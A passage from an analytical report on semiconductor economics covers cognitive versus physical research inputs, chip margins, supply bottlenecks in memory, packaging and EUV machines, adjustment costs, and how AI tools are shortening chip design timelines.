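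### Research needs equipment too

Research budgets pay for salaries, but also for pilot lines (small production lines for trying out new processes), test wafers, measuring instruments and computers for simulation. A forecaster estimating what AI could add has to separate the thinking from the equipment and materials.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, separate research from production experience and investment with one assumption, that human cognitive work makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. This lowers r from about 5 to about 3. They give no measurement to support the 60%, and they describe their note as rough.

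Suppose total research input is C^0.6 × P^0.4, where C is cognitive input and P is physical input. Doubling both doubles total research input. Doubling only C raises it by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52, which is 0.6 of a doubling. If a full doubling of research input doubles price-performance five times, 0.6 of a doubling doubles it three times (0.6 × 5). In a formula of this type, called Cobb-Douglas, each exponent equals that input's share of spending as long as firms spend their budgets efficiently, so spending shares are the natural evidence to look for.

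*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that equipment and software account for about 4% of research spending at American universities overall, 7–11% in engineering, 14% in chemistry, and 15% in physics and materials science. It also cites an estimate of less than 15% for Belgian companies. If equipment took 15% of chip research spending and thinking took the rest, the cognitive share would be 85% and r would be about 4.3.

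That is probably too high for chips. The university figures count purchases of equipment and software, but not the wafers and chemicals used up in experiments or the wages of technicians who run the machines. Research on a new process node also needs far more expensive equipment than a university laboratory. The cognitive share must also vary within the industry. It is likely to be well above 60% at a fabless company like Nvidia, where most research is design work on computers, but it could be well below that at a chipmaker developing a new node. For the industry as a whole, 60% is plausible, but it is hard to rule out 40% or 80%, which would give an r of 2 or 4 respectively.

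The Cobb-Douglas formula, more importantly, assumes that thinking can always replace experiments at a steady rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which inputs are harder to substitute. When two inputs strongly depend on each other, growth eventually slows to the pace of the slower-growing one. The table applies this to chip research, holding physical input fixed and starting from the same 60% share. The middle row uses the formula 1 / (0.6/C + 0.4/P), where C and P both start at 1.

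| How easily thinking replaces physical work | Research input with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times the thinking | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.0 times | 15.8 times | None |
| With difficulty (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Not at all | 1 time | 1 time | 1 time |

For a small increase in thinking, the first two rows give nearly the same answer, so an r of 3 is reasonable either way. But with a hundred times the thinking, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives more than six times as much effective research as the middle row. A forecast of what happens when AI greatly expands cognitive research therefore depends more on how far analysis and simulation can replace test wafers than on whether the share is 50% or 70%. Historical spending shares are not enough to determine the extent of this substitution, because thinking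 and experiments have never been so far out of proportion.

An analyst could also combine this adjustment with the one for learning from production experience. Lowering r from 5.2 to 4.0 for learning and then multiplying by 0.6 gives 2.4. This figure is cautious because the deduction for learning is probably too large.

### Cases that could separate the causes

The best evidence would come from events that changed research, output or investment while leaving the others alone. A few episodes come close.

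In 1986 the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement under which the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to produce less. Output fell for political reasons, not because research had slowed. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the effect on 64- and 256-kilobit chips was like a rise of about 25% in Japanese firms' costs. The effect on the 1-megabit chip, which was just entering production, was much smaller. The episode is a weak test of learning by doing because Irwin and Klenow infer costs from prices and market shares. A firm that holds back output under government pressure will appear to have higher costs even if its factories run as well as before. Data on yields before and after the agreement would show whether the lost production had slowed learning.

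Another approach is to compare firms that make the same product. Earlier work by Finan and Amundsen, cited by Irwin and Klenow, estimated that American and Japanese makers of 16-kilobit chips both had yields of about 2% in 1978. By 1982, the estimates were 26% for American firms and 39% for Japanese firms, even though Japan had the smaller market share. If these estimates are right, something other than volume explains the gap, such as better engineering or management. However, the yields come from a model fitted to market data, and Irwin and Klenow's own estimates show no general Japanese advantage in learning.

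Intel left the DRAM business in 1985, and by 1991 it was three years behind memory makers in adopting new nodes, perhaps partly because it had lost the experience of making memory in high volume. But it then adopted a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and by 1997 it had caught up without making DRAM again. Research and investment could evidently make up for the missing experience, at least for a follower that could buy tools already developed for others.

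Despite its long experience and large research budget, Intel took about five years instead of two to bring out 10 nm processors after introducing its 14 nm node in 2014. Its research spending had been rising for decades, so the delay is a reason not to treat research spending as a reliable measure of progress. The delay is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because Intel's failure to solve a particular set of manufacturing problems didn't stop its rivals.

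Nvidia and AMD made their graphics chips at 28 nm from 2011 until 2016, skipping the 20/22 nm generation because it offered little or no saving. Without a new node, any improvement in those years had to come from design, yield, larger dies or lower margins. Coyle and Hampton report that GPU price-performance grew 39% a year from 2006 to 2015. That period covers most of the pause, but the trend is too coarse to show whether progress slowed after 2011.

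The strongest evidence for the role of research is that in the 1990s chipmakers began introducing new nodes every two years instead of every three. Sematech, an American research consortium, sponsored a road map of which technologies the industry would need and when, so that makers of lithography machines, materials and design software could have them ready at the same time. Flamm credits this coordination with raising the pace of innovation for more than a decade, and there was no sudden jump in accumulated output to explain the change. But chipmakers still had to build and equip fabs for each new node, so better-organised research could speed up progress only because they were also willing and able to invest faster.

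## Judging how factory capacity and profit margins affect price

Scarcity can raise a chip's price without changing its production cost, as happened during the shortages of 2026. The extra money becomes profit for whoever owns the scarce capacity.

The gross margin, m, is the share of the price left after the seller has paid for production. The price equals the production cost divided by (1 − m), so:

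FLOP/s per dollar of price = (FLOP/s per dollar of production cost) × (1 − m)

Suppose a chip costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000, a margin of 80%. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $12,800, and buyers would get 2.5 times as much computing per dollar from the same chip.

### What an Nvidia chip costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the production cost of a Blackwell GPU that reportedly sells for $30,000–40,000. The table compares each cost with a price of $35,000.

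| Part of the price | Amount | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 3% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 3% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | About $500 | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | 82% |

The logic dies do all the arithmetic but are among the cheapest parts. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. Roughly 64 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so each working die costs about $450. The memory estimate is 192 gigabytes at about $15 per gigabyte, or about $2,900 in total.

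The cost of failed packaging is the least certain, with a range of $420 to $1,700. When a chip fails after packaging, Nvidia also loses the dies and memory inside it. If 80% of packages work, Nvidia needs 1.25 sets of dies and memory for each chip it can sell, and the extra quarter of a set costs about $950.

Nvidia's actual margin on Blackwell is probably below 82%, because it sells most of these chips inside servers and racks whose other parts have lower margins. The company's overall gross margin has been about 73%. Nvidia also pays for its research and software out of its gross margin, so its profit is smaller.

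The $6,400 includes other companies' margins too. TSMC's gross margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. If TSMC earned that margin on the B200's dies, the $900 of dies cost TSMC about $365 to make.

How much a component shortage raises the final price depends on how Nvidia responds. If memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $3,600 more to make, including the added cost of memory lost in packaging. If Nvidia added only that amount to the price, the price would rise 10%. If it kept its margin at 82% instead, the price would rise 56%, to about $55,000.

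### How scarcity raises the margin

Suppose factories can make 100,000 chips a month at a cost of $6,400 each, and that doubling the price halves the number buyers want. At $20,000, buyers want exactly 100,000. Then demand grows by 40%, so at the old price they would want 140,000. The price has to rise to $28,000 to bring that number back to 100,000. Production cost hasn't changed, but the margin has risen from 68% to 77%, and a dollar buys 29% less computing.

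If the factories later expand to 140,000 chips a month, the price can return to $20,000. It won't fall close to $6,400 unless other firms offer something equally good, because Nvidia's margin depends on its lack of close rivals as well as on scarcity, and new factories remove only the scarcity. SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85%. If the B200's is about 80%, buyers pay a quarter less for each dollar of production cost than they did with the H100, although the two figures come from different cost models.

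A chip designer can also leave its price alone and make customers wait. Cloud companies that already own chips can then charge higher rents, so they collect the profit from scarcity and the chip designer does not.

### Google's TPU and Nvidia's GB300

Epoch AI gives Google's TPU v6e a score of 5.9 and Nvidia's GB300 a score of 2.3 for performance per dollar in late 2025, relative to the H100. The TPU therefore looks like about 2.5 times better value, but its price is only what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin.

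If Google had sold the TPU v6e at a gross margin of 60%, its score would have dropped to 2.3, the same as the GB300's. The score would have been 1.6 at Nvidia's company-wide margin of 73%, and 1.2 at 80%. Differences in pricing could therefore explain the entire gap between the two chips.

The GB300's GPU carries 288 gigabytes of memory, 96 more than the B200. With the extra memory, costlier packaging and additional losses, it costs roughly $8,500 to produce, by the same method as for the B200. Epoch AI's score implies a price of about $42,000. If Google could have a GB300 built for $8,500 plus a partner's margin, it would get better value than from a TPU v6e as long as that margin was below about 50%. Epoch AI doesn't give the partners' margin but describes it as typically lower than Nvidia's.

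All or nearly all of the 2.5-fold gap may therefore come from pricing, so these figures are not good evidence that Google has better technology. The score also counts only peak arithmetic. Memory is the largest cost in a B200, so a chip with less memory would score higher, even if it ran large AI models more slowly.

Google still saves money by avoiding Nvidia's margin, but it has to pay its own chip designers, a cost that Epoch AI's price leaves out. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, and those prices will allow a fairer comparison.

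The difference in pricing also affects the trend in what the average dollar buys. If buyers had moved half of their GB300 spending in the last quarter of 2025 to TPUs at Google's cost, the average score would have risen 41%, from 2.3 to 3.3, without a better chip. That is nearly a year's growth at the recent rate.

### Capacity in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip companies in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the tightest. The table combines the wafer, packaging and memory figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology* with ASML's output of standard EUV machines.

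| Capacity | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Latest yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, millions a year | 2.2 | 3.4 | – | 53% |
| CoWoS packaging, thousand wafers a month at year end | 35–40 | 65–75 | 90–110 | 43% |
| High-bandwidth memory, sales in billions of dollars | 18 | 35 | – | 94% |
| Standard EUV machines | – | 44 | About 65 | 48% |

**Leading-edge wafers.** TSMC reports its revenue from each node but not the number of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that number by dividing the revenue by an estimated price, about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer. Its 3 nm estimates for 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, perhaps because TSMC's actual price was above $20,000.

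Wafers limited AI chip production less than memory or packaging did. AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so these companies could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers, without waiting for a new fab. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious limit as AI chips move to 3 nm and use a larger share of the leading-edge supply.

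TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. Much of the new capacity won't produce anything until 2027 or 2028. The second Arizona fab is due to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's summary of TSMC's October investor conference, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

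Meanwhile, TSMC is getting more from its existing plants. It shipped 4.5 million wafers of all types in the third quarter of 2026, about 10% more than in the previous quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). It also plans to convert 5 nm lines to 3 nm, though this leaves less capacity for chips that still need 5 nm.

TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% to 66.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the cost of making a wafer stayed the same, that implies a 21% price increase. Part of the rise could also come from fuller factories, which spread fixed costs over more wafers. Even a 21% increase would add only about $190 to the cost of a B200's dies, around half a percent of the chip's price.

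TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, based on the midpoints of trade-press estimates. The four chip designers used nearly all of this capacity at the end of 2024 and 80–85% after the 2025 expansion. Epoch AI estimates that packaging also fell from 19% of their component spending at the start of 2024 to 15% at the end of 2025. A severe shortage thus eased within about a year, once TSMC had nearly doubled its capacity. But demand has kept growing, and TSMC still described it as strong in October 2026.

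**High-bandwidth memory.** Memory became scarce partly because each new chip uses more of it. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. The four designers spent $32 billion on memory in 2025, up from $12 billion in 2024, and in the second half of 2025 they used almost the entire world supply. All three manufacturers have sold nearly everything they can make, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

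Memory makers negotiate prices privately with each customer, so there is no public price series for high-bandwidth memory. The sales figures in the table reflect both higher prices and larger volumes, so buyers' budgets are a better indication of how much prices have risen. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, and that Meta raised its 2026 budget by $10 billion for the same reason. Microsoft therefore plans to spend about 15% more than the same purchases would have cost at the earlier prices.

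Memory makers have kept much of this money as profit. Samsung forecast that its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Samsung also sells ordinary memory and phones, but a jump that large is hard to explain without much higher prices.

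**EUV machines.** ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and is considering another 30% for 2028. Neither increase requires new clean rooms, according to StatementDog's transcript of ASML's July investor call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML still expects demand to exceed its output in both years. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that customers are already placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2030. Memory makers, which now account for 46% of ASML's equipment sales, compete with logic chip makers for its output.

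ASML can also supply more capacity by making each machine faster. A model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. If all 85 machines in 2027 were the new model, ASML would ship 48% more printing capacity than in 2026, compared with 30% more if they were all the 230-wafer model. Upgrades to machines already in fabs can add capacity sooner than new machines can.

A shortage of EUV machines mainly limits how many wafers fabs can make and has less effect on the cost of each wafer, because the machines are a small part of that cost. ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. A machine that processes 230 wafers an hour, 80% of the time for five years, prints about eight million layers at €30 each. If a wafer needs 20 such layers (an assumed figure), they cost €600. ASML and its main customers have agreed on higher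 prices that will start to take effect in 2027, but even a 20% increase would add only €120 to the cost of a wafer that sells for about $20,000.

**Power.** Electricity supply limits how many chips can run, though it isn't part of a chip's price. Adding 72,000 GPUs a month that each draw 1,400 watts, as Blackwell Ultra does, would require about 100 megawatts of extra supply every month, not counting cooling and other equipment. The electricity is relatively cheap. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, one GPU uses about $4,900 worth in four years, or 12% of a $42,000 purchase price.

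A power shortage could lower chip prices, because companies with nowhere to plug in new GPUs would buy fewer. It would also raise rents on the GPUs already connected. Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, so its sales data include any that are waiting for power.

### How much rents have risen

These shortages affect rental prices sooner than purchase prices. The rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose 120% between January and October 2026, according to figures from the data company Ornn that Asianet Newsable cites. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent, although chips normally lose value as they age.

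Other data show much smaller increases. The B200's hourly rent rose roughly 10–20%, from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). In the same source, the H100's rent rose from just under $2 to almost $3. Rents also change quickly. The H100's rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). By mid-October, one index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

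Rents have clearly risen, but it is unclear by how much. Customers with older fixed-price contracts pay less than the current market rate, so the average rent has risen less than the market rate has. If price-performance otherwise improves 49% a year, a 35% rise in rents (Ornn's figure for the H100) cancels about nine months of progress, and a 120% rise cancels about two years.

### GATE's adjustment costs

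Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* includes an equation for the extra cost of expanding quickly. Let N be the value of new hardware at its ordinary price, H the computing per year that an ordinary dollar buys, and Q the world's existing stock of computing. Total spending is then:

spending = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × N × H / Q)^χ − 1]

The adjustment time, a, determines how fast the stock can grow before extra costs become serious. The exponent χ determines how steeply they then rise. If x is the new computing added in a year as a share of the existing stock (N × H / Q), dividing spending by N gives the number of times the ordinary price that buyers pay:

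price multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x)

*GATE* sets a to two years, with a range of one to four, because a fab typically takes about two years to build. It sets χ to 4, with a range of 3 to 5, on the grounds that chip production is harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which it uses 2. The χ value for chips is based on judgement rather than measurement. The table shows the equation's results.

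| Computing added in a year, as a share of the stock | Default (a = 2, χ = 4) | Lowest values (a = 1, χ = 3) | Highest values (a = 4, χ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 1.3 times | 8.4 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times | 1.6 times | 24 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 2.3 times | 156 times |

With the default values, an industry that adds 100% of its stock in a year pays ten times the ordinary price. Adding half as much would take about a fifth of the total spending. The results vary so widely that the choice of a and χ can dominate a forecast. *GATE* describes a case with a = 1 and χ = 2 in which about 70% of investment is lost to adjustment costs, but the equation gives a loss of 27%, so the 70% is probably the share that remains.

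*GATE*'s defaults look too severe for AI chips. The world's peak AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. *GATE* assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so growth that fast means adding about 126% of the stock. At that rate, the equation gives a price 15 times the ordinary one. *GATE* bases the ordinary price on an H100 at about $40,000, so buyers would have had to pay about $600,000 for the same amount of computing, far more than they did. The $40,000 was also a market price during a rapid expansion, so it already included a scarcity margin, which the equation adds again.

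The equation in *GATE* also measures expansion in units of computing rather than chips, so it understates how much a better design can achieve when factory capacity is fixed. A chip design that is twice as fast doubles the computing a fab supplies without any new equipment, but in *GATE* the larger amount counts as faster expansion and raises the price multiple. If the industry was adding 100% of its stock each year, doubling the speed of every chip would give it only 28% more computing for the same spending. Measuring expansion by the number of wafers or chips would avoid this problem.

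### Temporary limits and long-run rates

In *GATE*'s equation, the price multiple depends on how fast the industry is expanding, not on its size. If yearly additions rise from 30% to 100% of the stock, the default multiple rises from 2.3 to 10, making computing 4.3 times as expensive as it would otherwise be. That would cancel almost four years of improvement at 49% a year. If additions then stay at 100%, the multiple stays at 10, and prices fall again as fast as the technology improves. If expansion slows, the multiple falls and buyers regain the lost improvement.

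Shrinking margins can likewise speed up price falls only for a while. If Nvidia's margin on a chip fell from 80% to 50%, price-performance would rise 2.5-fold, equal to 2.3 years of progress at the recent rate. A fourfold gain, as in the informal forecast for the years to 2045, would require the margin to fall from 80% to 20%. That would add about 7% a year over two decades, but leave Nvidia with little money for research.

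Even eliminating profit margins entirely would have a limited effect. A B200 that sells for $35,000 costs Nvidia $6,400. If all of Nvidia's suppliers earned 60% margins, the underlying cost would be about $2,600. Selling the chip at that price would make computing 14 times cheaper, but this is equal to less than seven years of price-performance improvement and could happen only once.

Factory capacity can affect the long-run rate of price-performance improvement if the technology improves through production or investment. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20%, and a lasting shortage of machines holds the growth of cumulative output to 40% a year instead of 60%. Learning would lower costs by about 10% a year instead of 14%, and the difference would last as long as the slower growth did. A shortage of EUV machines could also delay new nodes, since chipmakers need them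 to put better transistors into production.

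## Timing the path from a research result to a cheaper chip

A research result makes computing cheaper only once buyers can get chips that use it. Reaching that point takes two or three years for a new circuit layout on an existing production line, and longer for a better transistor. Faster thinking would greatly shorten some of this work but hardly affect the rest.

### From first design to first use

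Designers begin with the architecture, which fixes what the chip does and how its main parts fit together. They then describe the circuits in RTL (register-transfer level) code, which specifies how data moves through the chip from one clock tick to the next. During verification, other engineers simulate the code to find mistakes. Layout software turns the code into a plan of transistors and wires. At tape-out, the team sends the finished plan to the fab.

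A leading-edge chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. For Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running language models, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out. OpenAI says the chip took nine months, counting from the first RTL. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this stage usually takes 18 months to two years. By either count, OpenAI took roughly half the usual time.

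The fab then needs up to four months to process the wafers, and packaging the chip with its memory adds more time. By Shan and colleagues' count, Jalapeño taped out in late 2025. The first chips came back about half a year later, in May 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Samples were running a language model in OpenAI's lab by June. In late August, however, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start using it by the end of 2026, Mathur reported in *'We made a chip and it is fast'*. If OpenAI keeps to that plan, Jalapeño will have taken about a year to get from tape-out to first use, longer than from first RTL to tape-out.

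Some of this work can overlap. Engineers can write test software while the fab makes the samples, and a company can start production wafers before it finishes testing, at the risk of having to scrap them. But correcting the circuits requires repeating at least part of the fab process. The extra pass was worthwhile for Jalapeño, whose second version delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than its first.

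### From a new transistor to a new node

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that leading-edge fabs have needed one to two years of repeated production runs to raise yield. Each run takes months, after which engineers study the faulty chips, adjust the process and run more wafers. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day.

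Raising yield is only the last part of developing a node. Chipmakers have often introduced a new node every two years, but each takes longer than that to develop, so they work on several at once. TSMC, for example, is preparing its A16 node while still expanding 2 nm production. Problems can add years, as they did with Intel's 10 nm node.

A new node may also need more EUV machines, which the Samsung engineer says have a lead time of 12–18 months. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab. If the lead time ends at delivery, a chipmaker waits about 15 to 22 months between ordering a machine and using it. Grinding optics, making other specialised parts and calibrating the finished machine take up much of that time. A new type of machine takes longer because ASML has to develop it first.

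The same engineer estimates that building a leading-edge fab takes two to four years, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives several years. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and builders can't install the equipment until the structure is complete. But a chipmaker can build the fab, order the machines and develop the node at the same time, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of these durations.

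| Step | Usual duration | What takes the time | What can run alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and checking, first RTL to tape-out | 18–24 months | Mostly thinking, plus long computer runs | Writing software for the chip |
| First samples | 4–6 months | Waiting for wafers and packaging | Writing test software |
| Testing, corrections and reliability tests | About 7 months for Jalapeño | Thinking and waiting | Making production wafers, at some risk |
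| Raising yield on a new node | 1–2 years | Wafer runs, with analysis between them | Many experiments in each run |
| Developing a new node | More than 2 years | Thinking and waiting | Work on other nodes |
| Ordering and installing an EUV machine | 15–22 months | Waiting for parts, assembly and calibration | Building the fab |
| Building a fab | 2–4 years | Construction | Making machines and developing the node |

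### If thinking took a tenth of the time

The table shows how long a new design on an existing node would take if AI did all the thinking in a tenth of the time and nothing else changed. The starting figures are 20 months for design, which is within Ho's range, and 12 months from tape-out to first use, as with Jalapeño. The split between thinking and waiting is an assumption.

| Step | Usual schedule (months) | With thinking ten times as fast (months) |
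|---|---|---|
| Designing and checking | 16 | 1.6 |
| Computer runs for simulation and layout | 4 | 4 |
| Making the first samples | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and correcting faults | 3 | 0.3 |
| Making production wafers, with reliability tests alongside | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **32** | **14.9** |

The new design reaches buyers in about 15 months instead of 32, or 2.1 times as fast. Even instant thinking would leave 13 months of waiting. If the computer runs also took a tenth of the time, the total would fall to about 11 months. Thinking takes up 59% of the usual schedule here. This is close to the 60% of research inputs that Davidson and colleagues assume, but the match is a coincidence because the 59% is a share of calendar time.

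Development of a new node would speed up less. Suppose a chipmaker spends six months on preliminary design and simulation, goes through seven rounds of experiments, and then takes four months to make the first chips for sale. Each round takes two months of analysis and planning and four months in the fab. The last three rounds, which take 18 months, represent the yield work, and the number of earlier rounds is invented. The whole schedule takes 52 months, including 20 months of design, simulation, analysis and planning. Cutting those 20 months to two shortens the schedule to 34 months, so the node arrives about 1.5 times as fast.

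If better analysis let the chipmaker finish in four rounds instead of seven, the node would be ready in about 21 months. Machines and buildings could then become the slowest part, because the chipmaker might wait just as long for EUV machines, and a new fab would take longer unless construction had started early.

A shorter schedule also doesn't necessarily mean faster improvement. Assuming growth of 49% a year, if every design reached buyers 17 months sooner but was otherwise the same, price-performance would be about 1.8 times as high as on the old schedule but would keep growing at the same rate. To raise the growth rate, engineers would have to make each generation better, or learn from it quickly enough to bring the next one forward.

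### What AI has done in chip design

Google's AlphaChip, an AI system that learns by trial and error, decides where to place blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had helped lay out the previous three generations of Google's TPUs. AlphaChip doesn't invent the architecture, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes. Synopsys, a major maker of chip-design software, makes DSO.ai, which searches for better ways to implement a given design. Customers have used it for more than 100 production tape-outs, and Synopsys reports power savings of up to 25%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

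Newer systems use language models, which can write and revise circuit code, run design tools and interpret the results. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used one called ArchAgent to design a rule for choosing which data a processor should drop from its fast memory. In two days, ArchAgent produced a rule that beat the best existing one by 5.3% on a measure of processor speed, using records of Google's workloads. It took 18 days to gain 0.9% on an older benchmark that researchers had already worked on heavily, so AI, too, seems to find smaller improvements on well-studied problems.

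The reported time savings are smaller for longer stretches of work. Cadence, another maker of design software, says its agents cut a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. Synopsys reports a twofold speedup, or up to fivefold in select cases, for the whole path from specification to verified RTL, which usually takes a team four to six months. Tom's Hardware collected these figures in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) and warns that they come from the vendors or their customers and use different baselines.

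| Stretch of work | Usual time | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verification loop (Cadence) | 5 weeks | Under a day | More than 40-fold |
| Specification to verified RTL (Synopsys) | 4–6 months | 2–3 months | 2-fold |
| First RTL to tape-out (Jalapeño) | 18–24 months | 9 months | 2- to 2.7-fold |
| First RTL to first use (Jalapeño, against the example above) | 32 months | About 21 months | 1.5-fold |

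Turning verified code into a physical layout is harder to speed up. Agents get quick pass-or-fail answers from code tests, but a layout tool may run for days or weeks, and its results involve trade-offs between speed, power and area. Chipmakers can buy more computers to run many versions at once, but each agent must still wait for a run to finish before learning from it.

Circuit improvements also shrink when measured over a larger part of the chip. OpenAI reported that AI-assisted designs for Jalapeño improved a 16-bit multiplier by 56% over a human baseline and a 4-bit arithmetic block by 21%. The matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models, became only 10% smaller. Filling the saved space with more matrix units would raise peak speed by about 11% if enough power were available, a gain equal to about three months of progress at 49% a year.

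In November 2026 OpenAI said it had applied the same approach to AMD's chips. Its models improved circuits in AMD's next flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. OpenAI says the work took less than five months, compared with a year by conventional methods. If the full 14% became extra speed per dollar, it would equal about four months of progress at the recent rate, in addition to any gains from AMD's engineers and TSMC's newer nodes.

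AI has also sped up work on finished chips. OpenAI's models wrote and tuned software for Jalapeño's first samples, raising performance on one important operation from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. This is good evidence that fault-finding and tuning after tape-out can also go much faster, though the ratio overstates the gain because the starting point was so low.

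People still decide what to build. Two architects at the startup Architect Labs wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and AI then generated and verified the circuits in under two weeks. Architect Labs has run the design only on reprogrammable hardware and has not taped it out, so the claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt over a small Nvidia computer is a projection. Engineers at Synopsys' customers still approve the work at important checkpoints. OpenAI ran the standard industry checks on Jalapeño before tape-out because Ho sees no real alternative yet.

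It is hard to tell how much of Jalapeño's nine-month schedule was due to AI. The team averaged fewer than 100 people, but Broadcom did much of the physical design. OpenAI also avoided difficult features such as stacking chips. Starting from scratch probably slowed the team, since many projects reuse earlier circuits. Ho expects future designs to go faster than they would without AI, but won't promise they will take nine months.

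Companies may also use the saved time to improve a design instead of releasing it earlier. A hardware engineer commenting on AI for chip placement predicted this, because the industry is used to launching chips every one to two years. The engineer also predicted that verification would not be automated within ten years, which looks much too cautious after the results of 2026.

### The case for physical floors

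The Samsung engineer argues that even AI that did all digital office work at ten times human speed would do little to speed up chip manufacturing. The industry association SEMI projects that advanced capacity (7 nm and newer nodes) will grow 14% a year. The engineer expects such AI to raise that growth rate by 20–30%, to 16.8–18.2% a year, over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots were also available. After three years, fabs would have only 8–11% more advanced capacity than without the AI.

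The essay says that AI might speed up process and yield engineers' desk work by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that it could improve construction planning and train technicians. But ASML's suppliers would still need time to make more parts, wafers would still take months to process, and engineers would still have to run them to find faults that no one had anticipated. Sensors also may not record the signal that would explain a defect, and then better data analysis wouldn't help.

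By this account, robots would add little because leading-edge fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repairs. A general-purpose robot would have to be more reliable than a trained technician, since fitting the wrong seal in a machine could be extremely expensive. Technicians are in short supply, but entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks, so training more people is faster than manufacturing millions of robots.

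The engineer acknowledges that the 20–30% is a guess based on three years of experience in fabs. Much of the data needed to improve it is confidential. The essay also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure matches ASML's plans for 2026. The error matters little to the argument, which depends on machines being scarce and slow to make.

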